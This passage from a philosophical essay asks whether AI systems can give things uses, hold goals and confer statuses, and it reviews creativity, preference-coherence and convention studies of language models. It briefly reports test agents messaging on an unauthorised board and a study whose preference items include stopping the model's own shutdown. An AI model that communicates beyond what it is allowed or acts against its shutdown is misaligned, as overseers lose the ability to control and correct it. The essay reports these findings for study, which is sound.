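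He finds one partly in how models learn, but his description of this is out of date. He writes that developers sample from a model only when it is in use, not during training. In reinforcement learning, however, the model samples its own outputs, and the scores of those outputs determine how its weights change. This is the kind of training in which Butlin finds agency.

Responsibility also requires more than having purposes of one's own. A toddler who drags a box to the cupboard to reach the biscuits treats the box as a step and pursues a goal that nobody gave her, but she can't yet be held responsible for what she does.

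### Which accounts allow which sense

The accounts give roughly the following results for the greenhouse robot and similar systems. Several of these results are inferences, because not all of these philosophers discuss such machines.

| | Treating a stone as a doorstop | Having an end that nobody handed over | Giving a status that binds others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | only if it could be conscious | only if it could be conscious | only under rules that people accept |
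| Dennett | yes, if this makes the best sense of what it does | possible, as it is for people | possible |
| Millikan | yes, because fetching the stone has a derived function | possible, through training | possible |
| Dretske | yes, if it learned to | possible, through learning | unclear |
| Organisational view | unclear | only if it maintains itself | unclear |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | yes, on most theories of desire | possible | unclear |
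| Keshet | only in a derived sense | no | no, because it can't commit itself |

The last column doesn't simply follow from the others, because even a thing with no purposes can settle a status. A coin toss decides which team kicks off because both teams have agreed to accept the result. If the gardener and his neighbours agreed to let the robot decide who may use their shared path each morning, its decisions would likewise bind them only because they had agreed, even if those decisions were wiser than a coin toss.

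A robot could bind others in its own right only if it were among those whose acceptance counts. Searle thinks this requires *collective intentionality*, the capacity to intend or believe something together with others. Two violinists in an orchestra intend to play the symphony together. If one practises at home and hears a stranger next door happen to play the same piece in time with her, she and the stranger don't intend anything together. Searle argues that no number of separate intentions adds up to a shared one, even if each player also has beliefs about what the other intends. Robots that merely adjusted to one another's movements, however smoothly, would therefore not be accepting a status together.

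This is harder to say about Dennett's robots, which can communicate and form alliances. Suppose several of them put stones beside the places where they recharge. Each keeps away from the others' places, objects when another robot fails to do so, and agrees today to give up its own place next spring. Searle could say that without consciousness none of this is acceptance, and Keshet could say that no robot is answerable for its promise. But if accepting a rule consists in being disposed to follow it, to object when others break it, and to make agreements under it, then the robots have accepted a rule that no human made, and the places are reserved under it.

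## What AI systems do when they give things uses, goals and statuses

The robot that props open a greenhouse door is imaginary, but researchers have given real AI systems comparable problems. They have asked language models for unusual uses of a brick, made them choose one outcome from each of thousands of pairs, and let groups of them settle on a shared name. These experiments test how much of the behaviour that philosophers argue about actually occurs, though they can't determine what an intention is.

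### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can find a new use for an object. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window, and an engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or something to crack coconuts on. Nobody could write down every use that either object will ever have.

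1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. One use doesn't follow from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight tells you nothing about coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only draw conclusions from the categories and properties it started with.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use that wasn't already implicit in what it started with.

The first step is plausible but shows less than it seems to. Nobody can list every tune in advance, but a simple program can still produce a new one. The second step is also true, but people don't usually derive one use from another. They work out a use from the object's shape and material, and a program might do the same. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if it had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and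 that coconuts are breakable. They deny that this would be a discovery, because the answer was already implicit in the program's premises. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on knowing that hard corners break things. If nothing that follows from existing knowledge counts as a discovery, people seldom discover new uses either.

Their point about relevance is better. Suppose a robot bumps into the block at random and detects that it is hard and sharp, and that it slides to the left. How could the robot tell that the hardness will help with the coconut and the sliding won't? Roli and colleagues think that organisms can tell because things matter to them, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. Jaeger still thinks so, and in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he discusses the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as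 a fundamental difference between living things and AI.

Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They reply that designers still choose the training data and the measure of success. That is true, but a robot whose designers set its goal might still find a new way to reach it. They add that an AI system's outputs never come from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights are such a history.

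A current language model could probably answer that hardness matters and sliding doesn't. This would be poor evidence that the model discovered this, though, because Roli and colleagues published the coconut example in 2022 and the model's training data may include it.

### Unusual uses for a brick

In the Alternative Uses Task, psychologists name an everyday object and ask for as many unusual uses as possible. According to *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), language models have in some cases matched or beaten the average person. But *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the research as contradictory, with people doing better in some experiments and machines in others, probably because the methods differ.

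Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared the range of human and AI answers. They collected uses for a brick and a knife from 241 people and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, produce a matching number. Software then placed each use on a kind of map, with similar meanings close together. The usual clusters included building things and weighing things down, and uses far from these clusters scored high. Crushing a brick to make dye or stacking bricks for a giant game of Jenga would score high.

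The human answers scored higher by about 1.3 standardised units. Because this gap might come from comparing hundreds of people with one model that repeats itself, Moon and colleagues also compared people's uses for a brick with those of 66 different models. The gap was still about 1.5 units. Human raters found the human uses furthest from the models' answers slightly more original than the rest in the comparison with 66 models, and about equally original in the comparison with GPT-5-mini, so these uses weren't just bad ideas.

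The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its map depends on software that measures similarity of meaning. An automatic scorer also rated the originality of the models' answers. Researchers are still checking how closely such scores match human ratings, including in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026).

A model can give a wider range of answers without giving any new ones. A man who suggests using a brick as a doorstop is remembering doorstops, and a model's strangest suggestion may come from an obscure web page. Developers train most models on much of the same text, so it isn't surprising that their answers overlap. We should expect this overlap if the models mostly recall common uses, but it doesn't prove that they do, because two engineers with the same education might also arrive independently at the same new idea. The task also doesn't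 require anyone to test the suggestions, such as whether the crushed brick would dye a shirt.

### The right object and the wrong part

A use for an object can succeed or fail at solving a practical problem. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on about 14,000 household problems. In each problem the usual tool was missing and the models had to find a substitute, such as the tip of a key to open a sealed box. The models received a part-by-part description of every object in the scene. On average they chose the intended object 51 per cent of the time, but both the intended object and the intended part only 19 per cent of the time. They did better when the intended use was fairly common.

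The models appear to have done poorly, but GPT-5.2, one of the ten tested, also wrote the descriptions, problems and answers. Qian and colleagues had a language model check that nothing else in the scene would do the job better, but nobody tried the solutions on real objects. A model that proposed a better solution than the one in the answer key would have lost the point. None of the ten was among the leading systems of autumn 2026, so newer models may do better.

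To build the answer key, GPT-5.2 listed about 157,000 uses for parts of household objects, from ordinary uses to emergency ones. If even one of them works and nobody had thought of it before, Roli and colleagues are wrong that an algorithm can't find new uses. The list probably contains such a use, but nobody seems to have checked.

Other studies have the same difficulty finding out whether a use would work. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) has a language model score each solution from 1 to 5 for feasibility. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), a study of how to make models' ideas more varied, recruited 720 reviewers. Those who judged unusual uses rated usefulness separately from originality, which is sensible, since a use can be original simply because it wouldn't work. But the reviewers, like the language model, rated the uses without trying them.

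A prompt can also easily give the answer away. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) asks a model for unconventional tools that might do a job, but the instructions include the example "using a coin instead of a screwdriver", so a model that proposed a coin would only be copying.

Sceptics will say that all these models recombine what people have written, which is why they do worse with rare uses. Defenders will reply that people also recombine what they know, and that a use can be new even if all the knowledge behind it is old. To decide between them, researchers could wait until a model's training has ended, then make an unnamed object with an odd shape and an unfamiliar material. They could give people and robots the same problem to solve with it, and count only the solutions that worked. To test Jaeger's claim about relevance, they would also have to not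 state the problem, and see whether the robot did anything about a door that kept blowing shut. If it did, this would show only that the robot can treat a thing as being for something, since its concern for the greenhouse might still come from its developers.

### Inventing a goal and having one

Language models can invent goals. *CreativityNeuro* includes an exercise called the Task Task, in which models make up new challenges and people rate the results for creativity and originality. The models don't have to pursue the challenges. Inventing a goal doesn't require having it, just as a careers adviser can suggest ambitions to a pupil without sharing them.

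Some researchers let AI systems choose what to attempt next. One such system, OMNI-EPIC, writes programs for new environments, guided by models of what people find interesting. People therefore supply the standard for choosing tasks, though they don't pick the individual tasks themselves.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models and people choose different goals when they direct their own learning. This could be because models have ends of their own that are unlike ours, or because they have no ends and respond to small features of their instructions.

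METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. This is good evidence that agents can adopt means their operators neither chose nor wanted, but not that the agents had a goal of their own, because they could have used the board to pursue the task they already had.

### Whether a model's preferences fit together

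If a model had values, we might expect its choices to be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 510. They then looked for a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. The numbers fitted the choices of larger models better, and the researchers concluded that models form more coherent values as they become more capable. The numbers also give exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life.

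In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this claim with outcomes from the same list. They argue that fitting numbers to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also predict new choices. They turned each of 100 outcomes into a "ladder" of seven versions, each better than the one before. A ladder might begin with a river where a few fish survive and end with one where salmon breed every year. If a model prefers the fourth version of the river to a new library, it should also prefer the fifth version to the library.

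They compared every rung with 30 outcomes from outside its ladder, 20 times each, in 16 configurations of various models. When a model had to choose between two rungs of one ladder, it chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time. But when it had to choose between a rung and an outside outcome, its support for the rungs rose or held steady all the way up the ladder in only 59.5 per cent of cases. This is like a person who prefers a river with salmon to one without, but would give up the river with salmon for the library and keep the river without.

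Model size made no consistent difference, as the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show. "Reasoning" here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Cases with no reversal | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Most models still leaned towards the higher rungs overall, so their choices weren't random. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that always made the same choice, whatever the rung, would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, about 80 per cent, but its choices changed very little from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of that score may reflect insensitivity to the improvements rather than coherent values.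 Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, and although people reviewed them, the final checks relied on GPT-5.5. The ladders may therefore match some models' rankings more closely than others'.

Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes, but a model's choices can also change when only the surrounding text changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models rank countries differently in different deployment contexts. It also applies this test to utility functions like those Mazeika and colleagues fitted, using 50 outcomes that include stopping the model's own shutdown. If an exchange rate between lives depends on whether the model is deployed as a tutor or a travel agent, it is hard to call it the model's own value. People also behave differently at work and at home, but we would worry about someone who valued foreigners' lives less in one place than in the other.

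According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), AI systems have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", because developers and users select them for being useful. One objection is that people also acquire most of their preferences. Coherence is weak evidence either way, because a clerk may apply his employer's priorities consistently without sharing them, and most people have purposes of their own that don't fit together very well. Incoherence matters more if it is so severe that we can't say what the model prefers, but these results don't show that.

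Researchers could learn more by observing what a model does when nobody asks for its preferences. They could give it a long task and see whether it accepts a lower score to bring about something it had earlier said it preferred, and whether it still does so when the instructions are worded differently. They would also need to check the training records to make sure that nobody had rewarded it for doing this.

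Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a test that comes close to this in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. It averages a system's scores from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence and coherence. Volition here means starting things that go beyond the instructions. They haven't yet tried the test on any system, and the average is a poor guide to whose purposes a system has. A system that scored 0 on volition and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, which is in the second-highest of five levels, even though it had never started anything itself. For our question, the volition score would be more useful than the average.

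### A shared name without duties

Groups of language models can also agree on a convention without anyone choosing it for them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair picked a name from a short list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents had a record of only their own recent rounds, and their instructions didn't mention a wider group. Each group still settled on a single name.

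The experimenters used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Groups sometimes favoured particular names even when agents on their own showed no preference, so the result didn't simply reflect individual preferences. A few agents that kept using a different name could also get the rest to adopt it.

This is less surprising because the experimenters gave points for matching, so an agent had a reason to repeat whatever had worked before. Similar games are also well known in the social sciences, and a model trained on descriptions of them might produce the expected behaviour.

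Even if the convention is genuine, it isn't a status. If everyone in an office calls the photocopier Gerald, a newcomer who calls it the copier may confuse people, but she hasn't wronged anyone, whereas someone who crosses a border without permission breaches a duty. An agent that picked the wrong name lost points, but nothing in the game gave another agent a right to the correct name. The name also gave its bearer no new powers, whereas a banknote gains powers by being money.

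A sceptic can therefore say that each agent merely adjusted to its partners, though a defender can reply that human statuses may have begun with conventions of this kind. The children who protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game suggest a further test, in which an agent watches two others and has no points at stake. If it objected to a breach, accepted a good excuse, and respected an exception that the others had agreed in advance, that would be more like accepting a rule than avoiding a loss.

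Language models might still imitate human protests, since their training data contains many examples. To rule out imitation, the rule would have to arise among the agents and resemble no familiar human rule. Using such a rule would help with the dispute over whether the agents only coordinate, but it wouldn't satisfy Searle, who requires states that could become conscious.

### Categories that nobody accepted

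Algorithms may already be changing social life in a way that doesn't involve agreement. A program rejects a job application, raises an insurance premium or approves a loan within minutes. To do so, it may put people into an unnamed category that changes as new data arrive. Kőszeghy (2024), in *Mindless Scrolls*, calls these categories "modulatory algorithmic kinds" and argues that they are *social kinds*, groupings such as married people and citizens.

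Kőszeghy argues that such a category is a real kind and not an arbitrary list, because its members share several properties, which makes it useful for predictions. It is a social kind because it depends on minds and representations and has large effects on groups of people. But digital data and code hold it together, and it doesn't depend on people collectively recognising it. Kőszeghy concludes that social reality depends on minds in a weaker way than Searle's theory allows.

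The last part seems right about the categories. An applicant may belong to one without knowing it, and without anyone at the bank knowing it either. Searle can reply that people need only accept a general rule, as they do with banknotes they have never seen. People do accept that banks may decide whom to lend to, which explains why the bank's refusal is valid, but the category isn't part of any rule they have accepted. Similarly, an economy can be in a recession before anybody has noticed.

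But a category of this kind isn't a status function either, because being in it gives an applicant no rights or duties. It affects her only because the bank acts on it, and the bank's power to refuse her does depend on people accepting that power. A sceptic will therefore say that the program only sorts applicants and that the bank's decisions give the sorting its effect. A defender will say that the program created a category no person had thought of, and that people's lives now differ depending on whether they are in it.

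One could separate these claims by taking away the institution's authority and leaving the program running. If the law forbade lenders to use the category, the program could go on sorting applicants, but nobody would be refused a loan because of it. This would show that the category's effects on borrowers depend on a status that people have given to banks. A program that recommends songs or videos is a better example for Kőszeghy, because it needs no such authority. It can steer a group of listeners towards the same music even if they don't know that they are a group and nobody has given the program a right to decide what they hear.
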